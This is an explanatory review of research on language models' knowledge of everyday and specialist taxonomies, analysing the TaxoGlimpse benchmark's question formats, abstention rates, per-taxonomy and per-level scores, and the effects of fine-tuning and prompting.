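# Language models' knowledge of everyday and specialist taxonomies

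## What a taxonomy is and how a language model is questioned about one

A taxonomy is a classification in the form of a tree, in which every category is a kind of the category above it. Online shops use taxonomies to organise their goods, hospitals to record diagnoses, and biologists to classify species. Large language models learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text, much of which mentions such categories, so researchers have begun to test how much of the classification itself the models learn. These tests matter in practice because people still build many taxonomies by hand, and Aggarwal et al. (2026), who study classifications of research topics, describe that work as expensive, slow and apt to produce outdated results. The tests also matter for science, because anyone who wants to find a category inside a model's internal workings should first know whether the model can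 handle that category.

Google's product taxonomy contains the chain Home & Garden > Kitchen & Dining > Cookware & Bakeware > Cookware Accessories > Pot & Pan Lids. Home & Garden is the root, the top category of its tree. Pot & Pan Lids is a leaf, because no category lies below it. A category's level is its distance from the root, so Home & Garden is at level 0 and Pot & Pan Lids is at level 4. The link from a category (the child) to the broader category directly above it (the parent) is an is-a relation. *LLM-Hype* (Ji, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dalmatian, which is a dog, so a program that stores this link can apply to dalmatians what it stores about dogs in general. The relation is looser between shopping categories. Kitchen and dining is not a kind of home and garden, so the relation makes sense only for the products in the two categories.

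The specialist chain leads to *Verbascum chaixii*, the nettle-leaved mullein, a plant of southern Europe. It comes from the taxonomy of the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), a United States agency, and runs from Eukaryota (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) through Streptophyta (land plants and their closest algal relatives), Magnoliopsida (flowering plants), Lamiales (an order that also includes mint and olive), Scrophulariaceae (the figwort family) and *Verbascum* (the mulleins) to the species itself. A shopper who has never seen Google's tree could work out most of the path to pot lids, but few people could supply Lamiales. The last step, from *Verbascum* to *Verbascum chaixii*, is easier because the species' name contains its parent's name.

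These seven levels are a simplification. Sakamoto and Ortega (2021), in *Taxallnomy*, counted 41 ranks in the NCBI tree in November 2020, along with many groups that have no rank. Botanists also place the mullein in the eudicots and, within them, the asterids, but the chain above omits both groups. Comparisons of biological taxonomies often simplify in the same way. For example, *SILVA, RDP, Greengenes, NCBI and OTT*, which compares five taxonomies, keeps only the nodes at seven main ranks. The depth of a category in a test therefore depends partly on which levels the person who prepared the tree chose to include.

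An ontology is a formal description of a field that contains a taxonomy along with definitions, properties and logical rules. One example is the Ontology of Adverse Events (OAE), which covers harmful events after medical treatment. It is meant to standardise how people record such events and to let computers reason over the records. A test of only an ontology's is-a relations does not cover its definitions and rules, so a good score does not show that a model has mastered the whole ontology.

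### Ten taxonomies, from eBay to the NCBI

The main benchmark for comparing models is TaxoGlimpse, a fixed set of questions that Sun, Xin and colleagues (2024) built from ten publicly accessible taxonomies in eight fields. In *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?*, they put the questions to eighteen models. They looked for taxonomies that differ in popularity, size and shape, each widely used in its own community. The smallest has 595 categories and the largest about 2.19 million.

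| Taxonomy | Field | Categories | Levels | Who uses it | Average Google results per name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay Categories | Shopping | 595 | 3 | Buyers and sellers on eBay | 812,618,000 |
| Schema.org | General | 1,346 | 6 | Web developers who label the data on their pages | 722,188,000 |
| Amazon Product Category | Shopping | 43,814 | 5 | Buyers and sellers on Amazon | 522,649,000 |
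| Google Product Category | Shopping | 5,595 | 5 | Google Shopping, for price comparison | 307,108,000 |
| ACM-CCS | Computer science | 2,113 | 5 | Researchers who classify their papers | 127,609,000 |
| GeoNames | Geography | 689 | 2 | Users of the GeoNames database of places | 64,361,000 |
| Glottolog | Languages | 11,969 | 6 | Linguists | 27,740,000 |
| ICD-10-CM | Diseases | 4,523 | 4 | Hospitals and insurers in the United States | 13,231,000 |
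| OAE | Adverse medical events | 9,547 | 5 | Researchers who record and combine reports of such events | 516,000 |
| NCBI Taxonomy | Organisms | 2,190,125 | 7 | Genetic sequence databases | 6,000 |

The counts describe the trees as Sun and colleagues prepared them. For Amazon and Google, for instance, they folded everything below level 4 into level 4. The trees also differ in shape. GeoNames has only two levels, with nine roots and 680 categories directly beneath them. Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages and dialects, has 245 roots, most of them language families, and well over half its categories are at the lowest level. In the NCBI tree, about 94% of the categories are species.

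Every test of this kind uses the taxonomy as the answer key, but taxonomies can change. Even the NCBI tree, which has an unusually strong claim to be the standard, is a best estimate that its curators revise. According to NCBI, the international partnership of sequence databases decided in 1996 to use the tree as its only source of classification, and Dublin Core's *NCBI Taxonomy* page adds that every sequence submitted to those databases needs one of the tree's identifiers (numeric codes that stand for categories). But NCBI's own disclaimer, which *Taxonomy Identifiers (TaxId) for Biodiversity Genomics* reproduces, calls the database "not an authoritative source for nomenclature or classification" and refers readers to the scientific literature.

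Sun and colleagues downloaded their copy in September 2023. The following year NCBI (2024) announced a new higher-level classification of birds, budding yeasts, bacteria, archaea and viruses, and in February 2025 it replaced "superkingdom" with "domain" as the rank of Eukaryota. The change of rank doesn't affect the benchmark, because its questions never mention ranks. But if a bird family has moved to a different order, a model that gives the current answer would be marked wrong. Nobody seems to have counted how many questions this affects. The announced revisions should make no difference for plants such as the mullein.

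### How the benchmark separates everyday from specialist

Sun and colleagues drew 100 category names at random from each taxonomy, searched Google for each exact name and averaged the number of results. They treat the four taxonomies with the highest averages (eBay, Schema.org, Amazon and Google) as common, with categories that ordinary people know, and the other six as specialised.

An eBay category gets on average more than 100,000 times as many results as an NCBI one, so it is hard to dispute that eBay is everyday and NCBI specialist. Where to divide the taxonomies between them is less clear. Google's shopping taxonomy, the last on the everyday side, averages 2.4 times as many results as ACM-CCS, the first on the specialist side. There are larger gaps within each group, since eBay averages 2.6 times as many results as Google's shopping taxonomy, and ACM-CCS about 21,000 times as many as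 NCBI. Popularity is a continuous scale, and counting four taxonomies as everyday rests on a judgement about what ordinary people know.

A larger difficulty is that a search engine matches words rather than the meanings a taxonomy classifies. One of the leaves of ACM-CCS is Boosting, a family of machine-learning methods that combine many weak predictors into a strong one. A search for the word also returns pages about boosting immunity, sales and phone signals. This inflates the counts for Schema.org even more. Its top category is Thing, and Intangible is below it. Both are ordinary English words, but their use as categories is familiar mainly to people who write code for web pages. The same chain includes StatusEnumeration and PaymentStatusType further down. Words like Thing probably account for much of Schema.org's average, which is the second highest in the table.

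Long names lower the count. Most people know the word "cholera", but very few pages contain the exact name of the ICD-10-CM leaf beneath it, "Cholera due to Vibrio cholerae 01, biovar cholerae". OAE has the same problem with names such as "blood phosphorus abnormal AE", a database label for a finding that a doctor would phrase differently. An average over 100 names is also more sensitive than a median to a few very large counts. Because the sample ignores levels, the NCBI figure effectively measures how often people write species names, and is almost no guide to how often they write "Eukaryota".

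The ranking therefore roughly indicates how much text about a field a model was probably trained on, but it is a poor guide to any single category. For a single category, the number of pages where child and parent appear together in the right sense would be a closer measure of the text from which a model could have learned the link.

### Two forms of question

The yes/no form names a child and a possible parent. For the mullein, the question is "Is Verbascum chaixii a type of Verbascum?", and the model may reply yes, no or "I don't know". Sun and colleagues adapt the wording to the field. For the shopping taxonomies, they ask whether one group of products is a type of another group of products. This wording suits pairs such as Kitchen & Dining and Home & Garden, where the first is only loosely a type of the second. They got similar results when they replaced "a type of" with "a kind of" or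 "a sort of".

Each sampled child appears in two questions, one with its true parent, where the right answer is yes, and one with a false parent, where it is no. The difficulty of the test depends largely on the choice of false parent. Take the figwort family, Scrophulariaceae, whose parent is the order Lamiales. An easy negative is any other category from the parent's level, such as Primates. A hard negative is a sibling of the true parent, in this case another order of flowering plants, such as Asterales, the order of daisies and sunflowers. A model can reject Primates just by knowing that figworts are plants, but it needs some knowledge of botany to reject Asterales.

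For a level-1 category, easy and hard negatives both come from the same set, the other roots. GeoNames has only two levels, so this is true of all its "easy" and "hard" questions.

In everyday taxonomies, the official answer to a hard negative can conflict with ordinary usage. If a question paired Pot & Pan Lids with a neighbouring category called Cookware, the official answer would be no, because the lids are listed under Cookware Accessories, but many English speakers would say yes. An error on such a question reflects disagreement with Google's classification more than ignorance about cookware. Biological names leave less room for this problem, since a name like Asterales has no looser everyday sense.

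In the multiple-choice form, the model must choose the most appropriate supertype of the child from four options: the true parent and three of the parent's siblings. The wrong options are therefore always hard negatives. This form can still help a model, because it can compare the four options and pick the closest without having to decide how close is close enough, as a yes/no question requires.

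Both forms cover only the link from a child to its direct parent. *Verbascum chaixii* is also a flowering plant and a eukaryote, but the benchmark has no questions that skip levels.

Half of the yes/no questions have the answer yes, so random guessing scores 50% on average, and so does always answering yes. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. Scores on the two formats therefore can't be compared directly. For example, 62% on yes/no questions and 43% on multiple choice are both about a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score.

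Sun and colleagues define accuracy as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer. They report the share of such replies separately as the miss rate, though "abstention rate" is a plainer name. If a model abstains on a share *m* of the yes/no questions and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is (1 − *m*)/2, or 35% when *m* is 30%. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a model that scores below 50% has no relevant knowledge and sometimes abstains, or has a fair amount of knowledge but rarely answers.

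Differences of two or three points between neighbouring levels also deserve little weight, because each score rests on a limited number of questions. Sun and colleagues chose sample sizes at each level to give a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, which meant sampling 385 of the more than two million species in the NCBI tree. At level 1 of Schema.org they could use all 17 categories, but with so few, a single yes/no question moves the score by about three points.

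### Answers and internal representations

All these questions make up a behavioural test, which examines only a model's answers. A probe instead examines what the model computes while producing an answer. When a model processes the words "Verbascum chaixii", it splits them into short pieces and converts each piece into a long list of numbers, often several thousand. Each layer in a stack then recalculates the lists, using information from the surrounding text. The list for a piece of text at a given layer is its representation at that layer. A single number rarely means anything by itself, but similar texts tend to produce similar lists, and a pattern across the whole list can encode a property such as "plant". To find such a pattern, a researcher collects the representations of many names, labels each name as plant or animal, trains a small classifier, called a probe, on some of them and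 checks whether it sorts the rest correctly. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the numbers, so it can do little computation of its own to derive the category. The two methods can give different results. A model may answer incorrectly that figworts do not belong to Lamiales while a probe recovers the order from its representations, and it may place *Verbascum chaixii* in *Verbascum* merely because the two names share a word.

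## Yes/no and multiple-choice questions across ten taxonomies

TaxoGlimpse draws its questions from 9,795 sampled categories. Each category appears in a multiple-choice question and in up to three yes/no questions, which pair it with its true parent, an easy negative and a hard negative. Sun and colleagues group the yes/no questions into two sets, both of which include the true-parent questions. The easy set adds the easy negatives, for a total of 19,590 questions. The hard set adds the hard negatives and is slightly smaller, at 19,553, presumably because a few parents have no siblings that could serve as false answers.

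Sun and colleagues don't print the formula behind their sample sizes, but a standard one reproduces nearly all of them. It starts with the sample needed for a level of unlimited size:

n₀ = z² × p(1 − p) / e² = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2

Here *z* is the value that corresponds to 95% confidence, *e* is the margin of error and *p* is the accuracy assumed in advance. Setting *p* to 0.5 is the cautious choice, since it gives the largest sample. A level with only *N* categories needs fewer:

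n = n₀ / (1 + n₀/N)

The NCBI tree has 309 phyla at the level below its roots, so the sample size *n* is 384.2 / (1 + 384.2/309), or about 171.3, which rounds up to 172. The same calculation gives the sample of 385 species. It matches the published sample size at 36 of the 38 levels tested. The exceptions are eBay's two levels, where the published samples are two and three categories larger than calculated.

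This sampling affects how to interpret a score for a whole taxonomy. Species make up nearly all of the NCBI tree but only 21% of the categories sampled from it, so a model's NCBI score is closer to an average over the levels than to its accuracy on a category picked at random from the tree. The two figures would be quite different, because accuracy on species differs from accuracy on orders or families.

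The eighteen models date from 2022 to 2024. Three are commercial: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Claude-3 Opus from Anthropic. Fourteen are models that anyone can download, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Flan-T5, Falcon, Vicuna and Mistral families, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The eighteenth, LLMs4OL, is Flan-T5-3B with further training on taxonomies, using a method proposed in *LLMs4OL* (Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer, 2023). All the models received the same questions, with settings that make the answers as repeatable as possible. The scores below are for zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples.

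### Scores on the hard yes/no questions

| Taxonomy | GPT-4 | Claude-3 Opus | Llama-3-70B | Flan-T5-3B | LLMs4OL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.904 | 0.899 | 0.904 |
| Schema.org | 0.734 | 0.315 | 0.419 | 0.743 | 0.912 |
| Amazon | 0.806 | 0.668 | 0.770 | 0.781 | 0.849 |
| Google | 0.857 | 0.781 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.860 |
| ACM-CCS | 0.708 | 0.624 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.753 |
| GeoNames | 0.652 | 0.679 | 0.693 | 0.539 | 0.677 |
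| Glottolog | 0.626 | 0.244 | 0.388 | 0.584 | 0.711 |
| ICD-10-CM | 0.917 | 0.871 | 0.881 | 0.767 | 0.891 |
| OAE | 0.822 | 0.766 | 0.800 | 0.838 | 0.906 |
| NCBI | 0.653 | 0.449 | 0.551 | 0.593 | 0.725 |

The rows are ordered from the most to the least popular taxonomy by Google results. Random guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4 averages 0.83 on the four everyday taxonomies and 0.73 on the six specialist ones. The other four models also do worse on the specialist ones, by 6 to 15 points.

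Popularity is nevertheless a poor guide to the order within the table. The rank correlation between a taxonomy's popularity and GPT-4's score is 0.35, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Without ICD-10-CM and OAE, it rises to 0.83. Neither figure is precise with so few taxonomies, and dropping two because they don't fit isn't a fair test. But the comparison shows how much the link between popularity and accuracy depends on how these two medical taxonomies are treated. GPT-4 is about as accurate on ICD-10-CM as on eBay.

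GPT-4 scores 0.789 on the easy NCBI questions and 0.653 on the hard ones, according to the preprint of Sun and colleagues' paper. The true parents are the same in both sets, so the whole difference comes from the half of the questions with false parents, where the gap must be twice as large, about 27 points. The same reasoning gives about 30 points for ACM-CCS. In both computer science and biology, GPT-4 can often reject a false parent from a distant branch and still accept one close to the true parent.

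Google's shopping taxonomy shows a similar gap, about 21 points, although its categories are familiar. Some of those errors may well occur where the official tree differs from ordinary usage.

### Explanations for the exceptions

For OAE, Sun and colleagues suggest that the high scores might come from the similarity between the names of children and parents, as in "blood phosphorus abnormal AE" and "blood phosphate abnormal AE". For ICD-10-CM, they suggest that the classification may have been in the models' training data, since insurers and others outside medicine use it widely, for instance in billing. They tested neither explanation. Testing the first would require questions with the shared words removed, and testing the second would require access to the training data or at least a count of how often the codes and names appear in it.

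The two explanations could also both be true. "Cholera due to Vibrio cholerae 01, biovar cholerae" contains the name of its parent, "Cholera", so name overlap might help on ICD-10-CM as well.

One explanation for the low scores on NCBI, Glottolog and GeoNames, also untested, is that the internet has little text about these fields. This is plausible for NCBI, whose names are by far the rarest on Google. It fits GeoNames less well, because names from GeoNames return about five times as many results as names from ICD-10-CM, yet GPT-4 scores 0.652 on GeoNames and 0.917 on ICD-10-CM. The counts are rough, but the structure of GeoNames might be a better explanation. Its nine roots are lists of loosely related things, one of which begins "stream, lake". A model could define a tidal creek correctly and still choose the wrong root for it.

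An earlier experiment supports the idea that medicine is easier for these models than geography. Babaei Giglou and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge statements of the form "A is the superclass of B" from three sources, and scored its answers by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true statements it accepts. GPT-4 scored 78.1 on the 127 broad types of the Unified Medical Language System (a collection that links many medical vocabularies), 74.3 on Schema.org and 55.4 on GeoNames. TaxoGlimpse puts medicine, Schema.org and GeoNames in the same order. The agreement is only loose, because Babaei Giglou and colleagues made most of their false statements by reversing true ones and reported the best result from eight wordings.

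In a side experiment, Sun and colleagues asked about individual items instead of categories. For the Amazon and Google taxonomies, for example, they collected the names of real products and asked whether each belonged to its category, to the category above that, and so on up to the root. Unlike the benchmark's main questions, these skip levels. Across the six taxonomies with suitable items, accuracy again fell from everyday to specialist, with the same exceptions, ICD-10-CM and OAE. So the pattern doesn't depend on asking only about direct parents, though the experiment offers no new evidence on what causes it.

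### What "I don't know" does to the scores

Although Schema.org is the second most popular taxonomy, Claude-3 scores 0.315 on it, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The score is low because Claude-3 replied "I don't know" to 66% of the questions, and those replies count as wrong. It got nearly all of the rest right.

One adjustment is to divide accuracy by the share of questions answered, which is 1 minus the abstention rate. For Claude-3 on Glottolog, this gives 0.244 / (1 − 0.714), or about 0.85. Another is to assume that the model would have guessed on every skipped question and got half right, which adds half the abstention rate to the accuracy. Sun and colleagues make neither adjustment, so the last two columns below are calculated from their published rates.

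| Model and taxonomy | Published accuracy | Abstention rate | Accuracy on answered questions | Accuracy with guesses for skipped questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 Opus, Schema.org | 0.315 | 66.3% | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Claude-3 Opus, Glottolog | 0.244 | 71.4% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Claude-3 Opus, NCBI | 0.449 | 45.6% | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, Schema.org | 0.734 | 19.3% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4, Glottolog | 0.626 | 15.4% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
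| GPT-4, NCBI | 0.653 | 13.2% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-70B, Glottolog | 0.388 | 47.4% | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-70B, NCBI | 0.551 | 23.1% | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Claude-3's accuracy of 0.85 on Glottolog doesn't show that it knows the taxonomy better than GPT-4, which scored 0.74. Claude-3 answered only about 850 of the 2,980 questions, and if it skipped those it would have got wrong, its score overstates its knowledge of the whole taxonomy. GPT-4 answered about 2,500, so its score covers many questions of the sort that Claude-3 may have skipped.

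Selection causes a second problem, because the questions a model answers may not be split evenly between yes and no. Suppose a model answers only when two names look related, and the correct answer is yes for 85% of those pairs. It could then score 0.85 by always saying yes. Sun and colleagues don't report the split among answered questions, so the adjusted figures can't be compared with a fixed chance level.

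The column with guesses avoids both problems, but it assumes the models know nothing about the questions they skipped, which is probably too harsh. In this column, Claude-3 scores 0.60 on Glottolog, close to the 0.584 of Flan-T5-3B, a much smaller model that never abstains. GPT-4 scores 0.70, close to the 0.711 of LLMs4OL.

The gap between everyday and specialist taxonomies remains under all three ways of scoring. For GPT-4 it is 10 points on the published scores, 11 on the answered questions alone and 10 with guesses added. For Claude-3 it stays between 5 and 7 points. The scoring method does change the standing of particular taxonomies, especially Schema.org, and how the models compare with each other.

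Sun and colleagues regard the high abstention rates of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Vicuna models on Glottolog and NCBI as desirable, because a cautious model should decline to answer when it lacks knowledge. That seems right for a user who wants to avoid false statements, since Claude-3 gave wrong answers to only 4% of the hard Glottolog questions, compared with 22% for GPT-4. But abstaining also lowers a model's accuracy, so Claude-3 ranks far below GPT-4 on that measure.

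Abstention isn't always a sign of ignorance. Llama-3-70B scores lower on NCBI's easy questions (0.514) than on the hard ones (0.551), even though it gives fewer wrong answers on the easy set (9%, compared with 22% on the hard set). Its score is lower because it abstains on 40% of the easy questions, compared with 23% of the hard ones. It often replies "I don't know" to an absurd pairing when "no" would have been correct.

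### Multiple choice, and whether larger models do better

The models abstain much less on four-option multiple-choice questions than on yes/no questions. Llama-3-70B averages 0.694 over the ten taxonomies on the hard yes/no questions, with an abstention rate of 15%. On multiple choice, Sun and colleagues report an average of 0.791 and an abstention rate of 0.5%. The rise in score is larger than it looks, since chance is lower on multiple choice.

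Sun and colleagues attribute the lower number of abstentions on multiple-choice questions to the answer options. But the yes/no questions end with an instruction to answer "Yes/No/I don't know", while the multiple-choice questions list four categories and don't mention abstaining. Models may abstain less largely because the multiple-choice prompt doesn't offer "I don't know" as an answer.

The multiple-choice results help show whether a model abstained on yes/no questions because it lacked the knowledge. Claude-3 picks the right parent for 89% of the Schema.org categories, so it had the knowledge for many of the yes/no questions it declined. On Glottolog's multiple-choice questions, it still declines 40% of the time and scores 0.497. GPT-4 declines almost none of them and scores 0.683, which is more than halfway from chance to a perfect score but well below its 0.947 on eBay.

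The two forms also give different answers about size. The following averages over the ten taxonomies come from the published scores.

| Model | Hard yes/no accuracy | Abstention rate on yes/no | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.05 | 95% | 0.34 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.66 | 11% | 0.48 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.68 | 6% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.76 | 1% | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.69 | 15% | 0.79 |
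| Flan-T5-3B | 0.73 | 0% | 0.71 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 0.75 | 0% | 0.76 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.55 | 0% | 0.26 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.17 | 81% | 0.37 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.71 | 0% | 0.46 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.53 | 18% | 0.57 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.68 | 5% | 0.30 |

When abstention is not a factor, larger models score higher than smaller ones in every family except Vicuna. Sun and colleagues conclude from the yes/no results that larger models are not reliably better, noting that Falcon-7B beats Falcon-40B on every taxonomy. But Falcon-40B scores lower on those questions because it abstains on four in five, and Falcon-7B is only slightly above chance on them. On multiple choice, Falcon-40B scores higher than Falcon-7B, which is at chance. The larger Llama-3 also scores lower than the smaller one on yes/no questions, but 12 points higher on multiple choice.

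Vicuna-33B scores 0.728 on the hard yes/no questions about GeoNames, the best of all eighteen models, but 0.264 on the multiple-choice questions, no better than guessing. It doesn't abstain on either set. The model may have trouble with lettered options, or its yes/no score may partly reflect luck or an answering habit that happens to suit GeoNames. Either way, one of the two scores is a poor measure of what the model knows about geography, and a researcher who used only one question form couldn't have noticed the problem.

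### Further training on conversations and on taxonomies

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Sun and colleagues treat the Vicuna models as Llama-2 models fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, which are not specifically about taxonomies. At 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the hard yes/no questions rises from 0.05 for Llama-2 to 0.71 for Vicuna, because Llama-2-7B nearly always replies "I don't know" and Vicuna-7B almost never does. At 13 billion, accuracy falls from 0.66 to 0.53 on the hard questions and rises from 0.48 to 0.57 on multiple choice. Sun and colleagues suggest that conversations teach a model to handle the form of a question but add little knowledge of the subject. The results are consistent with this, although much of the loss at 13 billion comes from more frequent abstention.

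Training on taxonomies gives steadier gains. LLMs4OL beats Flan-T5-3B, the model it started from, on all ten taxonomies in the hard set and averages 0.819 against 0.725. Sun and colleagues report improvements of 12.9% on both yes/no sets and 17.0% on multiple choice. These percentages are relative, and the gains in accuracy are 9 points on the hard set, 10 on the easy set and 12 on multiple choice. The gains are largest for Schema.org, at 17 points, and between 12 and 14 points for GeoNames, NCBI, Glottolog and ICD-10-CM. On eBay, where Flan-T5-3B already scored 0.899, the gain is half a point.

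LLMs4OL also has the highest average of all eighteen models on the hard set, five points above GPT-4. That gap narrows by three points if GPT-4 receives credit for guessing where it abstained. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 is slightly ahead, at 0.837 to 0.830.

Some of LLMs4OL's gain may come from memorisation rather than knowledge, because its fine-tuning examples could have included links that the benchmark also tests. Sun and colleagues say that they adapted the original method to the additional taxonomies and followed its official details as far as possible, but they do not describe a data split that would keep the tested links out of the training examples.

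The risk is easiest to see in GeoNames. Babaei Giglou and colleagues built statements from all 680 links in the GeoNames tree, and TaxoGlimpse samples 246 of the same links. Babaei Giglou and colleagues documented their own precautions better. They reserved a fifth of the GeoNames statements for training, tested on the rest, and used only eight samples from each source's training set to make the fine-tuning examples.

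If Sun and colleagues also trained on eight links, memorising those links can explain little of the gain on GeoNames. The gain is about 68 of 492 questions, and eight links could determine the answers to at most 16. With a larger training set, memorisation could explain more.

Fine-tuning could also raise scores without either overlap or new knowledge. In the original experiment, fine-tuning on eight samples raised the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5's F1 on Schema.org from 42.7 to 91.7. Eight samples cannot have taught it a taxonomy of 797 types. They more likely taught it how to interpret the question, in particular which of the two categories should count as the broader one, since a typical false statement was a true one with the order reversed.

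Something similar may have happened in TaxoGlimpse. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to wider coverage of each field, but models would also score higher on hard negatives if they had learned better where a "type of" relation stops. Training on some of the taxonomies and testing on the others would help distinguish these explanations.

### Prompts with examples or step-by-step reasoning

Changing the prompt had less effect than fine-tuning. The five-shot prompts put five solved questions before the real one, some with a true parent and some with a hard negative. The chain-of-thought prompts add "Let's think step by step" after the question to make the model write out its reasoning before it answers.

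Worked examples mainly led models that often abstained to answer more questions. Without examples, Llama-2-7B scored about 20% or less on every taxonomy, but with five it matched Flan-T5-3B on some of them. Flan-T5-11B, which already never abstained, barely changed. Step-by-step reasoning made Llama-2-7B abstain even more often and left GPT-4's scores unchanged or slightly lower. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which are simple in form and require little reasoning. To say which order the figworts belong to, for example, a model must already have some idea of the answer, and five examples about other plants won't supply it.

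Adding information to a prompt can help. Ji and colleagues tested twelve models on is-a pairs from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and from an older collection of such pairs. They asked each question on its own, with definitions of the two categories, with details of the surrounding tree, and with both. Definitions generally gave the highest accuracy, while details of the tree brought no consistent benefit and sometimes lowered accuracy. Each of their five datasets has only 40 questions, so one answer changes a score by 2.5 points. The result still suggests that some errors come from not knowing what a category name means, rather than from not knowing where the category belongs.

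### The 30% fall, and what could replace a taxonomy

The abstract of the published paper is harsher than that of the preprint. In the preprint, Sun and colleagues wrote that models "can still not well capture the knowledge of specialized taxonomies" and of the lowest categories. In the published version, they wrote that models "perform miserably poorly" on the same material and added that the best model's accuracy drops by up to 30%. They also narrowed their claim about the domains where the best models are reliable. They had listed both shopping and the general field of Schema.org in the preprint, but the final text gives only shopping as an example, with an accuracy above 0.8. The hard-set scores are identical in the two versions, so the harsher tone does not reflect a new result.

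The "up to 30%" fall between taxonomies is an upper figure for one model under one way of scoring, and the typical difference between everyday and specialist taxonomies is closer to 10 points. The figure fits GPT-4, which falls from 0.921 on eBay to 0.626 on Glottolog, a drop of 29.5 points, or 32% of the starting value. The introduction also gives a relative fall of 30%, but for GPT-4's decline from the top of Glottolog to the bottom. GPT-4 isn't the best model on Glottolog, and the highest scores on the two taxonomies differ by only 21 points (0.921 and 0.711). Part of GPT-4's fall also comes from abstention. If it guessed on the questions it skipped, the fall would be about 22 points.

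Based on these results, Sun and colleagues recommend that people keep building specialist taxonomies by hand and let models replace the lower levels of everyday ones. They tested this on Amazon's taxonomy by removing every category at level 4 or below and using Llama-2-70B instead. For example, if the Pencil category under Stationery is removed, the model must pick the pencils out of a list of stationery products. Of the products it returned, 71% were correct, and it found 79% of those it should have.

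Sun and colleagues equate removing 59% of the tree's categories with saving 59% of the cost of building and maintaining it, which assumes that every category costs the same. The trial also starts from the correct list of stationery, whereas a working system would first have to identify Stationery as the parent of Pencil and would sometimes get this wrong. The model scores 0.806 on hard yes/no questions in this field, but even with the correct list, more than a quarter of the products on the page would be wrong, which a shop might not accept.

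All these scores come from models of 2024 and earlier. A limited search found no re-run of TaxoGlimpse on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest match is the small test by Ji and colleagues, whose twelve models include the newer Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, but it uses other categories and far fewer questions. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap between everyday and specialist taxonomies. The prompting results are perhaps the least likely to hold for newer models, because adding a sentence to GPT-4's prompt only weakly approximates the long reasoning that later models routinely do.

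## Accuracy from the root to the leaves

A model might know the broad categories of a field without knowing the narrow ones, so Sun and colleagues also scored each level of the taxonomies separately. A level's score covers the links from its categories to their parents, so level 1 covers the links to the roots. GeoNames has only one such level and can't show a trend. In seven of the other nine taxonomies, accuracy on the hard yes/no questions tends to fall towards the leaves.

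| Taxonomy | Hard questions at each level, from level 1 down | Accuracy towards the leaves |
|---|---|---|
| eBay | 176, 430 | Falls |
| Amazon | 438, 700, 748, 758 | Falls unevenly |
| Google | 258, 597, 653, 626 | Falls unevenly |
| Schema.org | 34, 276, 394, 410, 320 | Falls |
| ACM-CCS | 138, 450, 567, 370 | Falls |
| Glottolog | 500, 564, 584, 600, 732 | Falls |
| ICD-10-CM | 222, 550, 690 | Falls |
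| OAE | 638, 700, 670, 572 | Rises |
| NCBI | 344, 439, 636, 741, 766, 770 | Close to chance at levels 3 to 5, then jumps at level 6 |

The size of the decline varies by taxonomy. Most models stay near 80% at every level of the shopping taxonomies, and LLMs4OL reports scores above 90% throughout Schema.org. The decline is much larger on Glottolog, where GPT-4's score falls by 30%, though Sun and colleagues don't always specify whether that is relative or in percentage points. GPT-4's overall Glottolog score is 0.626. If it fell equally at each step between levels, a relative fall of 30% would take it from about 0.75 at level 1 to 0.52 at level 5, and a fall of 30 points would take it from about 0.79 to 0.49. Either way, it ends near the 0.5 expected from guessing.

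GPT-4 may not have been guessing, since it abstained on 15% of the Glottolog questions overall. If it abstained on 25% at the lowest level and scored 0.52 there, it was right on 69% of the questions it answered. Abstention can rise steeply with depth. In a system studied in *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (Xie, Lesperance and Taylor, 2026), GPT-4o named a class for every arthropod but a species for only 6%. Falling accuracy may therefore partly reflect how often a model declines to answer.

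Small differences in accuracy between levels are weak evidence of a real change. If each level has a margin of error of five points, the margin for the difference between two levels is √(5² + 5²), or about seven points. It is nearer six when accuracy is around 80%, as in the shopping taxonomies, but many of the differences there are probably smaller than that. The drop in Glottolog is well outside the margin. Agreement between models adds only limited evidence, because all eighteen answered the same questions. If the categories sampled at one level happened to be unusually hard, every model's score would dip at that level.

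### Where the lowest level is the easiest

The leading models score only slightly better than chance on levels 3 to 5 of the NCBI tree, which cover the links from order to class, family to order and genus to family. Most models improve abruptly on the last link, from species to genus. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because each species' name includes its genus. A person who knew no botany could use the name to accept *Verbascum* as the parent of *Verbascum chaixii* and to reject *Scrophularia*, another genus in the figwort family.

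They give the same explanation for the rise in OAE, and their example chain partly supports it. Near the top, "electrolyte lab test abnormal AE" shares only the stock words "abnormal AE" with its parent, "investigation result abnormal AE". At the bottom, "blood phosphorus abnormal AE" and "blood phosphate abnormal AE" are almost the same phrase. But shared words help only if the false parent lacks them, and a neighbouring category for abnormal blood sodium would also contain "blood" and "abnormal AE", leaving only "phosph" as a useful clue. Shared wording is probably a weaker clue in OAE than in species names, and only an experiment that changes the names could measure its effect.

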